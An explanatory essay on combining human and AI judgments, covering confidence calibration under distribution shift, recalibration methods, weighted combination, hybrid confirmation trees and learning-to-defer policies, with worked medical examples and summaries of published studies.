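There is some reason to hope that people's confidence will stay reliable when the cases change. A radiologist can see that an image is blurred and knows when they have moved from a screening programme to an emergency department. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that networks matched or beat people on clear photographs but did much worse than people on blurred or noisy ones. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that no network matched people across the full range of distortion. But both studies measured accuracy, and a person can be more accurate than a model and still be overconfident.

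Human confidence also changes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments*, De Gardelle and Mamassian (2015) showed people two kinds of moving-dot display, and people judged the dots' direction equally accurately in both. In one kind, the dots moved in similar directions, close to the dividing line between the two answers. In the other, the directions were more scattered but further from the line on average. Many people were consistently more confident about one kind, but which kind varied from person to person, and each person's bias was much the same a week later. A new scanner could likewise make one radiologist more confident and another less, without changing how often either is right.

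*Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* found that networks, like people, were more confident when an image was stronger, even though they were no more accurate. If the new cases are harder, the hard-easy effect suggests that people will become overconfident, as models often do.

No study appears to have compared how well calibrated people and a model remain on the same shifted cases. Steyvers and colleagues came close. They showed people photographs at four levels of noise and collected at least six answers to each version of each image. Some of their classifiers had never been trained on noisy images. People's accuracy fell as the noise increased, but including their confidence still made the combined answers more accurate at every level. The main results don't compare people's calibration with the classifiers' at each level, but the data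 are public, so someone could still do this.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) measured human and AI performance on familiar and shifted cases in three tasks. It argues that people have more chance to improve on an AI when the cases shift, because the AI gets worse. Under the higher-confidence rule, that chance helps only if the AI's confidence falls with its accuracy, or the person is already more confident.

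The relation between the human and the AI can also change. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for combining human and AI forecasts on every topic but one, then tested them on the topic left out. For social science experiments on agenda setting, these weights did as well as weights fitted to that topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, their squared error was about six times as large. The topics averaged only about four experiments each, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, an institution that has checked how its staff and its AI differ on one kind of case should check again on another.

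### Safeguards

A clinic could use software to compare each new image with the training data, and suspend the rule for images that look too different. The model's own uncertainty is a poor way to detect unfamiliar cases. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them letters, and most methods still produced confident answers. *Trust Issues* (2020) found that uncertainty estimates didn't reliably detect unfamiliar medical records either. Even a perfect detector of unusual images would miss a change in the base rate or a new discharge policy, because each image would still look familiar.

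Recalibrating on recent local cases can address all three kinds of change if the clinic knows the outcomes. Large errors show up quickly. Out of 50 answers given at 90% confidence, an accurate model would get about 45 right, while the overconfident model in the example would get about 35. Estimating the new figure precisely takes more answers, because an estimate from 50 would typically be off by 6 or 7 points. Once the clinic had replaced the model's 90% with 70%, the rule would follow the human, whose confidence is 80%, and be right in 63% of the disagreements.

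If outcomes take years to arrive, a clinic may have to recalibrate a model's scores without them. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* describes a model that estimates the result of a genomic test from tissue slides. The researchers rescaled its scores for new hospitals using only an estimate of the average test result there, which they could calculate from ordinary clinical data. Rescaling can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, but not errors on particular patients that come from the model relying on a shortcut.

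The most direct check on the rule is to record whether the human or the model was right in each disagreement. In the example, a clinic could set an alarm to go off if the model was right in 10 or fewer of 20 disagreements where the rule chose the model's decision. The alarm would go off about 6% of the time at the original site and 92% of the time at the new one. If the clinic saw 60 lesions a week and disagreements were as common as in the German melanoma study, it would take two or three weeks to collect 20 such disagreements, plus the wait for results. Checking every week would produce more false alarms, so the clinic might need a stricter limit.

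The clinic would also have to establish the correct diagnosis in a representative sample of disagreements. If it biopsies lesions only when the rule's answer is "melanoma", it will discover the rule's false alarms but not the melanomas the rule missed. It could follow up a random sample of the other patients, or ask independent experts to review their images.

The rate of disagreement gives an earlier warning, because a clinic can calculate it without knowing the outcomes. In 200 cases like those in the example, the number of disagreements would rise from about 52 to 76, while chance alone would typically move it by only about 6. But the rate doesn't show which party has got worse. If the model's 90% answers were still right 90% of the time and the human's 80% answers were right only 65% of the time, the clinic would see the same 76 disagreements. The model would then be right in 83% of them,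 so the clinic should keep following it.

Staff may not notice on their own that a model is failing. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied on a model more when the cases had shifted, even though it was less accurate on them. The decision to suspend the rule should therefore depend on limits set in advance, not on whether staff still trust the model.

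The institution also needs to decide what will replace the rule. In the example, letting the human decide would raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. But if the human had also become less accurate, and was right only 65% of the time, this change would lower accuracy to 65%. Until the clinic knows whose answers have become less accurate, it could ask a second clinician to settle disagreements. At the new site, that would add 38 judgements for every 100 such cases.

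## Can fitting put the two confidences on one scale?

An institution with records of past cases can correct each party's confidence before it compares the two. It can also weight the two reports instead of choosing between them. Both steps can improve decisions, but neither adds information that the reports lack.

### Two ways to fit a curve

Recalibration uses a list of past answers, each recorded with its stated confidence and whether it was right. A program fits a curve to this list, and the curve converts any future confidence into an estimated chance of being right.

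Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt proposed in 1999, assumes that the curve has a particular S shape. For a stated confidence c, one common version is

log-odds of being right = A × log(c / (1 − c)) + B

The program picks the A and B that make the recorded outcomes most probable. An A below 1 pulls extreme reports towards 50%, and B moves all reports up or down. With two possible answers and B fixed at zero, this is the temperature scaling that Zhang and colleagues used on chest X-rays. A report of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the clinic has to cap it first, for example at 99%.

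Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It starts with the accuracy at each confidence level. Wherever a higher level was less accurate than the one below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined accuracy. It repeats this until no such pairs remain.

Suppose a clinician has given 50 answers at each of four levels.

| Stated confidence | Right, out of 50 | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
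|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27 (54%) | 56% | 54% |
| 70% | 33 (66%) | 61% | 64% |
| 80% | 31 (62%) | 67% | 64% |
| 90% | 38 (76%) | 75% | 76% |

Here the best-fitting A is 0.47 and B is 0.04. Isotonic regression merges the 70% and 80% levels because the clinician did slightly worse at 80% than at 70%. If this clinician is 80% sure and a calibrated model disagrees with 70% confidence, the uncorrected rule picks the clinician's decision, but after either correction it picks the model's.

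Platt scaling is the safer choice with few cases, because it estimates only two numbers. But it assumes a logistic curve, and if the clinician's real curve has a different shape, more cases won't fix the error. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but in a small sample it also fits random variation. A common rule of thumb is to prefer Platt scaling below about 1,000 cases.

### One curve for everyone, or one each?

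A shared curve misstates each person's accuracy when people use the same number differently. Suppose one clinician says 85% on doubtful cases and is right on 65% of them, while another says 85% only when very sure and is right on 95%. If each contributes the same number of these cases, the shared curve converts both reports to 80%. The rule would then choose either clinician over a calibrated model that is 75% confident, although it should choose only the second.

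Personal curves avoid this but need far more data. In the example, the 75% that Platt scaling gives for reports of 90% would typically be off by about 5 points when fitted to 200 answers, and by about 11 when fitted to 50. A clinic with 20 clinicians would need about 4,000 labelled cases to get the 5-point error for each person's curve, compared with 200 for one shared curve. A compromise is to share A and fit only B for each person. Fitting B mostly requires knowing the person's average accuracy, which 60 answers typically give to within 5 or 6 points.

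Researchers often have to use one set of parameters for all their participants. Steyvers and colleagues did so because they had only a few observations of each person.

### What a curve can't add

Like simpler ways of rescaling confidence, a strictly increasing curve can change which party wins a comparison, but not either party's AUROC. (Isotonic regression can change it slightly by merging levels, but it learns nothing new about any case.)

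Recalibration can still make a large difference if a party's confidence already separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The inflated party described earlier reported 99% on its 80 right answers and 90% on its 20 wrong ones. Isotonic regression would convert those reports to 100% and 0%. Suppose this party is paired with one that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80%. After recalibration, the rule follows the partner on the 20 cases the first party gets wrong. If the two parties' errors are independent, the partner gets 16 of those cases right, so the pair's score rises from 80 to 96.

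### From choosing to weighting

Instead of correcting the two confidences and then picking a winner, an institution can add them up. Write each party's confidence as log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), with a plus sign if the party answers yes and a minus sign if it answers no. Call these x_H for the human and x_A for the AI. The combined score is

S = w₀ + w_H × x_H + w_A × x_A

and the decision is yes if S is above zero. When the weights are equal and w₀ is zero, the larger of the two log-odds settles the sign, so this is the higher-confidence rule. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the three numbers that best fit past outcomes.

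Unequal weights can correct for overconfidence. Suppose a human answers yes at 80% and an AI answers no at 90%, but the AI's log-odds are usually twice as large as they should be. The log-odds of yes, x, are +1.39 for the human and −2.20 for the AI. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the score is 1.39 − 1.10 = +0.29, so the answer is yes, with a probability of 57%. Under the higher-confidence rule, the answer would have been no.

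The constant w₀ accounts for the base rate. If both parties are calibrated and their evidence is independent, then by the earlier odds formula w₀ should be minus the logarithm of the base-rate odds. At a base rate of 10%, that is +2.20, which is enough to turn the earlier pair of "no, 60%" reports into a yes.

Weights can also account for errors the parties share. The table uses the earlier simplified model, in which a calibrated human is right 70% of the time and a calibrated AI is right 80% of the time.

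| Correlation | Higher-confidence rule | Best weights | Human's weight, if the AI's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 83.9% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 80.7% | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 78.1% | 80.1% | −0.22 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the best weights prevent the loss that the rule causes, but the pair does hardly better than the AI alone. Even at 0.4, the pair gains less than a point over the AI, so weighting here mostly limits the harm from a bad partner.

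The negative weight follows from a result that Steyvers and colleagues proved. In their model, more correlation lowers a pair's accuracy only until the correlation reaches the ratio of the weaker party's signal to the stronger's, which is 0.62 in this example. At that point, the human's report adds nothing to the AI's. Above it, the human's report mainly reflects noise that both parties share, so subtracting a fraction of that report makes the AI's signal slightly cleaner. A clinic that found a negative weight in a few hundred cases should probably set it to zero, since it could easily be due to chance.

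### Combining labels with probabilities

People don't have to state a confidence for a fitted combination to work. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, used only the label a person chose. They estimated how often people give each label for each true answer, and recalibrated the classifier by temperature scaling. For every possible answer, they then multiplied the classifier's probability by the chance that a person would give the observed label if that answer were true, and chose the answer with the largest product.

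Suppose a dermatologist calls 90% of melanomas and 30% of harmless moles "melanoma". That label is three times as likely for a melanoma as for a harmless mole, so a calibrated model should overrule it only when the model's probability that the mole is harmless is above 75%. The label "harmless" is seven times as likely for a harmless mole as for a melanoma, so the model should overrule it only when its probability of melanoma is above 87.5%. With two possible answers, the method is a threshold rule with a separate cut-off for each human answer. With more than two, the method uses how often people have confused each answer with the others, because people seldom supply probabilities themselves. The combination can then choose an answer that neither the person nor the model ranked first.

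Kerrigan and colleagues tested this on photographs, with convolutional networks of that time. The table shows error rates.

| Images | Human | Classifier | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, ten categories | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Noisy photographs, 16 categories | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

They also kept a classifier's answers fixed while making its probabilities more or less extreme. When the classifier was very underconfident, its answers had effectively no influence on the combination, which made about as many errors as the human alone. When the classifier was very overconfident, the human's answers had effectively no influence, and the combination made about as many errors as the classifier alone.

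Kerrigan and colleagues' method needed as few as ten labelled cases to beat both the human and the classifier. For one network, ten cases cut the calibration error from 5.2 to 3.0 points, and 5,000 cases did no better. The method needs far fewer cases than a personal Platt curve because it starts with sensible guesses, such as that the network will be overconfident, and uses the cases only to adjust them. If the guesses had been badly wrong, ten cases would have done little to correct them. The method also assumes that the human's and the classifier's errors are independent given the truth, which was roughly true for these photographs.

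### What human confidence adds

Steyvers and colleagues dropped that assumption and also used people's confidence ratings. Their Bayesian model estimates the correlation between the person's and the classifier's underlying scores, and treats each rating as a rough measure of the person's score. They fitted it to about 29,000 answers from 145 people and tested it on held-out images. The table shows how accurate a person and a classifier were together on the noisiest photographs, averaged over five convolutional networks.

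| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both parties' labels only | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 68.6% |
| Labels and classifier confidence | 70.7% |
| Labels and both confidences | 72.2% |
| All of these, plus each party's typical mix-ups | 74.8% |

Human confidence alone raised accuracy by 5 points, but it added only 1.5 points when the classifier's probabilities were already available. There was less to gain on the clearest of the noisy photographs, where accuracy rose from 89.5% with labels only to 93.3% with labels, human confidence and the classifier's probabilities.

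The correlation of about 0.4 was low enough for a classifier to be a better second opinion than another person, even when the classifier was somewhat less accurate. AlexNet, a weak network from 2012, was too inaccurate to be reliably more useful than a second person. The mixed pair beat both two people and two classifiers only when the person and the classifier were about equally good. Under the theory, even with no correlation, there is a limit to how much their accuracy can differ if the mixed pair is to beat both.

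### Weaker people, stronger models

Felipe Yáñez and colleagues replaced the Bayesian model with logistic regression in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. The regression gives each party's stated confidence a plus or minus sign depending on its answer, multiplies it by a fitted weight, and adds the results. This method uses raw confidence instead of log-odds but is otherwise the same idea, and it extends easily to more than two parties.

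Yáñez and colleagues ran their harder test on BrainBench, a benchmark from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. The task is to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a version with altered results. 171 neuroscientists made 503 judgements on 100 pairs of abstracts. The AI decisions came from three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and each model's confidence was measured by how much more predictable one version was to it than the other. Yáñez and colleagues tested each pair with weights fitted to the other 99.

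People were right in about 70% of their judgements, and all three models did slightly better. Adding a human still improved every team of one, two or three models, and a model did better with a human partner than with another model. This seems to be because the same abstracts were difficult for all the models, while people struggled with others.

When the researchers removed confidence and kept only the answers, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams of models. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that, with only answers to combine, a weighted vote between two parties can't beat the better one, because the party with the larger weight always wins.

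People's ratings were informative mainly at the top of the scale. Yáñez and colleagues divided the 0–100 slider into thirds and found that people were right 63% of the time in the lowest third, 67% in the middle and 82% in the highest. In log-odds, a rating in the highest third should therefore get nearly three times the weight of one in the lowest. Using the slider's position directly as the weight gives a rating of 80 four times the weight of a rating of 20. A more flexible version of the method could reduce that difference, but it was no more accurate, perhaps because 503 judgements are too few to show how the weight should change with the rating.

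On the noisiest photographs from Steyvers and colleagues, most classifiers were more accurate than people, and adding a human again improved every team of one or two classifiers. But with these photographs, removing confidence made no difference to the mixed teams. The classifiers gave high probabilities to most of their answers, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

Yáñez and colleagues chose models and test questions that kept the gap between people and AI small, because they expected a much stronger AI to gain little from a human. That fits the GPT-5-mini experiment, where people were 19 points behind the AI and even recalibrating the confidences added only 0.4 points. Their significance tests treat teams as independent observations, although the same human judgements appear in many teams, so the very small p-values overstate how certain the benefit is.

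### A second person instead of confidence

All these methods need past cases with known outcomes, or at least many past answers. The hybrid confirmation tree needs neither past data nor confidence ratings. When a person and an AI disagree, a second person decides, so the result is a majority vote of the two people and the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* gives its accuracy when all errors are independent. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the tree is right with probability

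h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The terms cover the cases where the first human and the AI are both right, where only the human is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the terms add up to 60 + 11.25 + 15, or about 86%. The second person judges 35 cases in every 100. In the simplified model with no correlation, the higher-confidence rule also reaches 86%, without a second person. Well-calibrated confidence can therefore improve accuracy as much as a second person's opinion, but the tree still works when confidence is poor.

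Under the same formula, the tree beats the AI alone when the square of a person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. People who are right 75% of the time have odds of 3, so the tree beats any AI that is right less than 90% of the time. Shared errors lower this limit.

*Beyond AI advice*, a study from spring 2026, compared the tree with showing people the AI's advice. It reanalysed ten existing datasets containing about 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. For each case, the researchers ran the tree with every possible pair of people who had answered without AI, then compared the results with the answers of people who had seen the advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

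The difference arises when the first human and the AI disagree. The table shows how often each method then ended with the right answer.

| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person in the tree | 71% | 47% |

People given advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The second person had no answer to defend and agreed with a correct AI twice as often. But when the AI was wrong, the second person still agreed with it more than half the time, which suggests that cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

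By these averages, the tree settles about 21 disagreements correctly in every 100 cases, as does always following the AI, while advised people settle 17 or 18. The tree therefore clearly improves on advice, but an institution content to let the AI decide alone may gain little from it. The results varied by dataset. The tree did better than advised people where they already beat the AI, and it narrowed the gap where they did worse than the AI.

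Advice can be the better method when people are poor at the task but willing to follow a good AI. The tree was clearly more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons where the AI also explained its answers. The three in which it did worse all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 51% of the time on that task and the AI 87%, so a second person was nearly guessing and couldn't help settle the decision.

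The tree's advantage over advice also depends on the second person's ability. For people in the bottom third of ability, the tree beat advice by 17 points when the second person came from the top third, but did 1 point worse when the second person also came from the bottom third. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors make the first judgement and keep its best diagnosticians for disputed cases.

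The second person was needed in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. This costs more than advice but less than a vote among three people. Across six datasets, *The hybrid confirmation tree* reports savings of 28% to 44% over such a vote, with accuracy up to 10 points higher. A fitted model could also reduce the cost of experts by estimating whether asking another one is worthwhile. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly and colleagues, 2025) makes this estimate from the correlations and reports large savings with accuracy still high.

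The people who settled disagreements in these reanalyses didn't know they were doing so. In a working clinic, the second doctor would see only disputed cases and might guess that the AI had objected, which could change their judgment. The studies also didn't compare the tree with the higher-confidence rule. At least one of the datasets, on skin cancer, includes the dermatologists' stated confidence, so researchers could run both methods on the same cases if the AI's probabilities for those images are available.

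## Does a trained deferral policy do better than the fixed rule?

A trained deferral policy can beat the higher-confidence rule when the type of case helps predict whether the human or the AI is likely to be right. It also saves labour, because the human sees only some of the cases. But most policies don't use the human's confidence in the particular case, and in tests with real human answers, complex policies have done barely better than simply deferring to the human when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.

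### What the policy learns

Suppose a clinic's records show that its dermatologists are right about 90% of flat, dark lesions on the face. When a model is 85% confident about such a lesion, the policy should hand it to a dermatologist. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the general condition. The best policy hands over a case x when

P(human right | x) ≥ P(model right | x)

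where x is everything the policy can use about the case, such as the photograph and the patient's age. The reason is simple. Handing over a case adds the first probability to the expected number of right answers, and keeping it adds the second, so picking the larger one every time gives the highest total. If a dermatologist's time is costly, the clinic can require the human's chance to exceed the model's by a margin.

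Most trained policies choose between the human and the model before the human has looked at the case, so they can only use human accuracy on similar cases. Suppose that on one kind of lesion, dermatologists are right 75% of the time and a model 80%. The policy leaves all these lesions to the model and gets 80% right. But suppose also that the dermatologists report 95% confidence on half the lesions and 55% on the other half, and that both figures are accurate. If the model is right 80% of the time in each half, the higher-confidence rule follows the dermatologists on the first half and the model on the second, and gets 87.5% right. Unlike the policy, though, the rule requires a dermatologist to examine every one of these lesions.

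The trained policy does better than the fixed rule when people's confidence is misleading. In the earlier example of a clinician who was equally confident about hard and easy cases, the rule chose the less accurate party each time. A policy that could distinguish hard cases from easy ones would learn to choose the more accurate party, and would get 82.5% right instead of 77.5%.

A policy can also wait for the human's answer and then estimate who is right from the case, both answers and both confidences. If a dermatologist answers "melanoma, 60%", the model answers "harmless, 90%", and the lesion was a melanoma in 35 of 50 similar conflicts, the policy follows the dermatologist. This variant needs joint records, and Peng and colleagues proved that no real combination comes with a guarantee without them. It can use the human's confidence without assuming it is accurate, but it saves no labour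 because the human still answers every case. The fitted combinations in the previous section work this way, whereas research on deferral mostly concerns policies that decide before the human answers.

### Estimating the two chances separately

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, built one model to make decisions and two more to predict errors. They used photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The decision was whether a patient needed to see a specialist. The method has four steps:

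1. A neural network learns from doctors' grades and makes a decision on each photograph.
2. A second network estimates how likely doctors are to be wrong about the photograph.
3. A third estimates how likely the first network is to be wrong.
4. The algorithm decides the photographs where the doctors' estimated error exceeds its own by the most, and doctors grade the rest.

Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. The best division of the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Some of that gain came from having more doctors grade each photograph the algorithm didn't take. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' grades fixed, so when the algorithm took half the photographs, twice as many doctors graded each of the others. A clinic that used the policy to save doctors' time would lose this part of the gain. The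 researchers also found the best division by trying many on the same photographs they used for evaluation, so the measured error rate is probably slightly too low.

The estimates of human error were also flawed, because the second network learned to predict whether doctors would disagree with one another, not whether they would be wrong. If a photograph misled nearly all the doctors in the same way, as Koriat's misleading questions did, the network would treat their judgments as reliable. When Raghu and colleagues sorted the photographs by the doctors' and the AI's true error rates instead of estimates, errors fell much further, so better estimates could prevent many more errors.

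Sorting by the algorithm's uncertainty alone still beat both the doctors and the algorithm, though by less than sorting by the two estimates did. The uncertainty is m(1 − m), where m is the algorithm's probability that the patient needs a specialist, and is highest when m is 50%. Sorting by uncertainty picked out 35% of all the photographs and sorting by the two estimates picked out 44%, and the algorithm made no errors in either set. A hospital that considers an algorithm's errors much worse than a doctor's could therefore still automate a large share of the work.

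### Adding a "defer" output

Training the model separately from the deferral policy can waste the model's capacity. If doctors are almost perfect on half of the cases, a small model that tries to fit every case will do worse on the other half because it uses capacity on cases it never needs to decide. Joint training avoids this because the model learns at the same time which cases to answer and how to answer them.

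*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) credits the first framework of this kind to a 2018 paper by David Madras and colleagues. Their loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) weights the model's errors by the probability of keeping a case and the human's errors by the probability of handing it over. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of it on photographs, the system learned never to hand anything over. The model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed the same, so training always favored keeping every case.

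Mozannar and Sontag instead give the network one extra output, "defer", next to the possible answers. The network assigns a probability to each output, and the largest one settles what happens. On a case whose true answer is y, the loss is

loss = −log p(y) − [human right] × log p(defer)

where [human right] is 1 if the human answered correctly and 0 if not. Suppose the network gives 39% to "melanoma", 17% to "harmless" and 44% to "defer", and the lesion is a melanoma. If the dermatologist was right, the loss is −log 0.39 − log 0.44 = 0.94 + 0.82 = 1.76. Training can reduce it by raising "melanoma", "defer" or both. If the dermatologist was wrong, the loss is only the first term, 0.94, and training reduces it by raising "melanoma" at the expense of the other two outputs.

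Over many cases, this works like a vote. Suppose that 100 lesions look alike to the network, that 70 are melanomas, and that dermatologists are right about 80 of the 100. Each lesion counts as one vote for its true answer and, if the dermatologist was right, another for "defer". That makes 70 votes for "melanoma", 30 for "harmless" and 80 for "defer". The average loss is lowest when the outputs match the shares of the 180 votes, which are 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share because 80 is more than 70, so the system defers, as the optimal condition requires. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore finds the best division of cases. Researchers call this property consistency.

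An institution may also want to know how likely the human is to be right. In the example, it can calculate this by dividing the "defer" output by the sum of the others, which gives 44/56, or about 80%. But an imperfectly trained network could put 60% on "defer", which would imply a 150% chance. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) avoids this by using a separate yes-or-no output for each answer and for "defer". *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024) says this version gives better estimates of the human's chance of being right.

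Consistency is less useful when the model is simple. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a weight on the first term of the loss in cases the human gets right. A low weight shifts training toward the cases the human gets wrong, but Verma and Nalisnick point out that any weight other than 1 removes the guarantee of consistency. In simulations with 200 random datasets and models that could only draw straight boundaries, a weight of 0, which lacks that guarantee, beat the method with separate estimates by 6.4 percentage points on average. Weights of 0.5 and 1 only matched it.

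Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, found that the earlier methods could fail even when straight boundaries would divide the cases perfectly. They proved that no efficient algorithm can always find such a division, under a standard assumption in computer science. They then proposed another loss:

loss = −2 × log(p(y) + [human right] × p(defer))

For the same melanoma, the loss is 0.37 if the dermatologist was right and 1.88 if not. When the dermatologist is right, the network can reduce the loss by either answering correctly or handing over, so it may be poor at the cases it hands over. If no dermatologist is available, the clinic can't safely fall back on it.

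### Fitting a policy to a finished model

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can fit a policy to the model's scores. It needs the score, a human answer and the true outcome for each of a number of past cases. Suppose it has 1,000 mammograms:

| Model's probability of cancer | Mammograms | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 700 | 665 | 651 |
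| 20% to 60% | 200 | 130 | 160 |
| Above 60% | 100 | 85 | 80 |

The policy sends the middle group, 200 mammograms, to the radiologist and leaves the others to the model. It gets 665 + 160 + 85 = 910 right, compared with 880 for the model alone and 891 for the radiologist alone. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers published in 2023, uses the same three kinds of record to learn when to rely on an existing model and when to rely on clinicians. The threshold rule that Jain and colleagues used for fact-checking is a simpler deferral policy with one cut-off.

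The policy can treat two cases differently even when the model is equally confident in both. Here it hands a mammogram with a 25% probability of cancer to a human but not one with a 75% probability, although the model is 75% confident in its answer each time. A cut-off on the model's confidence would treat the two mammograms alike.

### Comparisons between methods

Many of these studies include a method called "compare confidence", which compares a model's confidence with another model's estimate of whether the human will be right, as in the method of Raghu and colleagues. Despite its name, this method differs from the higher-confidence rule because it doesn't ask people how sure they are.

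Mozannar and Sontag compared the "compare confidence" rule with a jointly trained policy on small photographs labelled by crowd workers, who were correct about 95.2% of the time. Only 5,000 of the training photographs had human answers, so a program predicted which of the others people would have got wrong. The jointly trained policy scored 96.3% and "compare confidence" scored 95.1%, but the jointly trained policy sent people more than twice as many photographs (48% compared with 21%). On tweets that might contain hate speech, where the human was simulated, the two scored 92.9% and 92.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

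Mozannar and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 12 tasks. Three used simulated experts and nine used real human answers, on subjects such as chest X-rays, noisy photographs and whether defendants would reoffend. The table shows average accuracy for each group of tasks.

| Method | Simulated experts | Real human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, 2023 loss | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| Joint training, one-vs-all | 84.8% | 86.1% |
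| Joint training, 2020 loss | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Compare confidence (two estimates) | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| Cut-off on the model's confidence | 80.9% | 86.6% |

With simulated experts, the 2023 loss scored much higher than the other methods. With real people, the simplest method had the highest average, but the top four are too close to rank. Some test sets had only 200 to 240 cases, so half a percentage point is about one case, and four of the nine tasks used the same photographs with different amounts of noise. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying "compare confidence" first and say that it outperforms the cut-off, but with real human answers the cut-off scored higher than "compare confidence" on six of the nine tasks.

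A policy that ignores the human can do this well if the human's advantage over the model grows steadily as the model's confidence falls, because a cut-off on that confidence is then enough to decide when to defer. This is common when the same cases are hard for both but the model's accuracy falls faster than the human's, as in the fact-checking experiment.

A confidence cut-off fails when the model is equally confident about two kinds of case but people are good at only one of them. Suppose a model is 70% confident, and right 70% of the time, on both moles and rashes, while a doctor is right about 90% of moles and 50% of rashes. If the two are equally common, a cut-off gives 70% accuracy whether it sends every case to the doctor or none. A policy based on the kind of case as well as confidence can send only the moles to the doctor, which gives 80% accuracy.

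One of the simulated experts was an extreme version of this doctor, perfect on five of ten categories of photograph and guessing on the other five. With this expert, the cut-off scored 74.7% and the policy trained with the 2023 loss scored 79.5%. Because real people's strengths rarely follow the categories so neatly, results with simulated experts tend to exaggerate how much a trained policy can add.

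None of these comparisons includes people's own stated confidence. The data for such a test already exist for the noisy photographs, because Steyvers and colleagues asked the people who labelled them to rate their confidence. Researchers could recalibrate those ratings and compare the higher-confidence rule with the trained policies on the same images.

### Predicting the best division

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) comes closer to testing a policy against stated confidence. Its main aim is to predict which division of labour will work best without trying them all. A hospital could automate any set of cases and give doctors full, partial or no information from the AI on the rest, which makes too many combinations to test.

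Their method relies on one curve, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after learning that the AI puts the probability of "true" at x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is higher than that, a person should decide the case, and if it is lower, the AI should.

To estimate the curve, they asked 1,501 people to judge 30 factual statements each, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no access to the web. People could search for evidence and earned more for accurate answers. When the AI's estimate x was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was nearly certain, they would have done better by agreeing with it. People did better than the AI when x was between 33% and 69%, so the best policy lets them decide those statements and automates the others.

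The same curve predicts the results of untested policies. Suppose the AI decides the statements it is sure about, and people learn only that 57% of the remaining ones are true. At 57%, the curve predicts that people will be about 64% accurate. Agarwal and colleagues tested five policies on 2,000 new people.

| Policy | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when sure, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
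| AI decides when sure, people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was about 73.3% accurate. Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy, and the predicted order was almost exactly right. The largest error was for people working without the AI. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, but statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people, so people did better than predicted. Most of the benefit in the experiment came from dividing the statements well between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they decided added only 0.2 points, which could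 be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested how much a policy could gain from people's own reports. Participants had given a probability for every statement, so the researchers fitted a classifier that combined these probabilities with the AI's. It scored 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the best policy, which never used people's reports to decide whom to follow. Stated confidence added almost nothing in this experiment, and using it would have required people to judge every statement.

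This doesn't test the higher-confidence rule. People gave their probabilities after seeing the AI's, so the two weren't independent. The classifier also corrected for overconfidence, which the rule would not do. For example, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. The rule would have chosen the answer of a person who was certain, but right 71% of the time, over that of a calibrated AI that was 90% sure.

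A direct test would be easy with the same data, because people gave about 16,000 independent probabilities in the trials without AI help, and the AI's probability for each statement is known. The human and AI probabilities were only weakly correlated among false statements (0.20) and among true ones (0.13), which is favourable to the rule.

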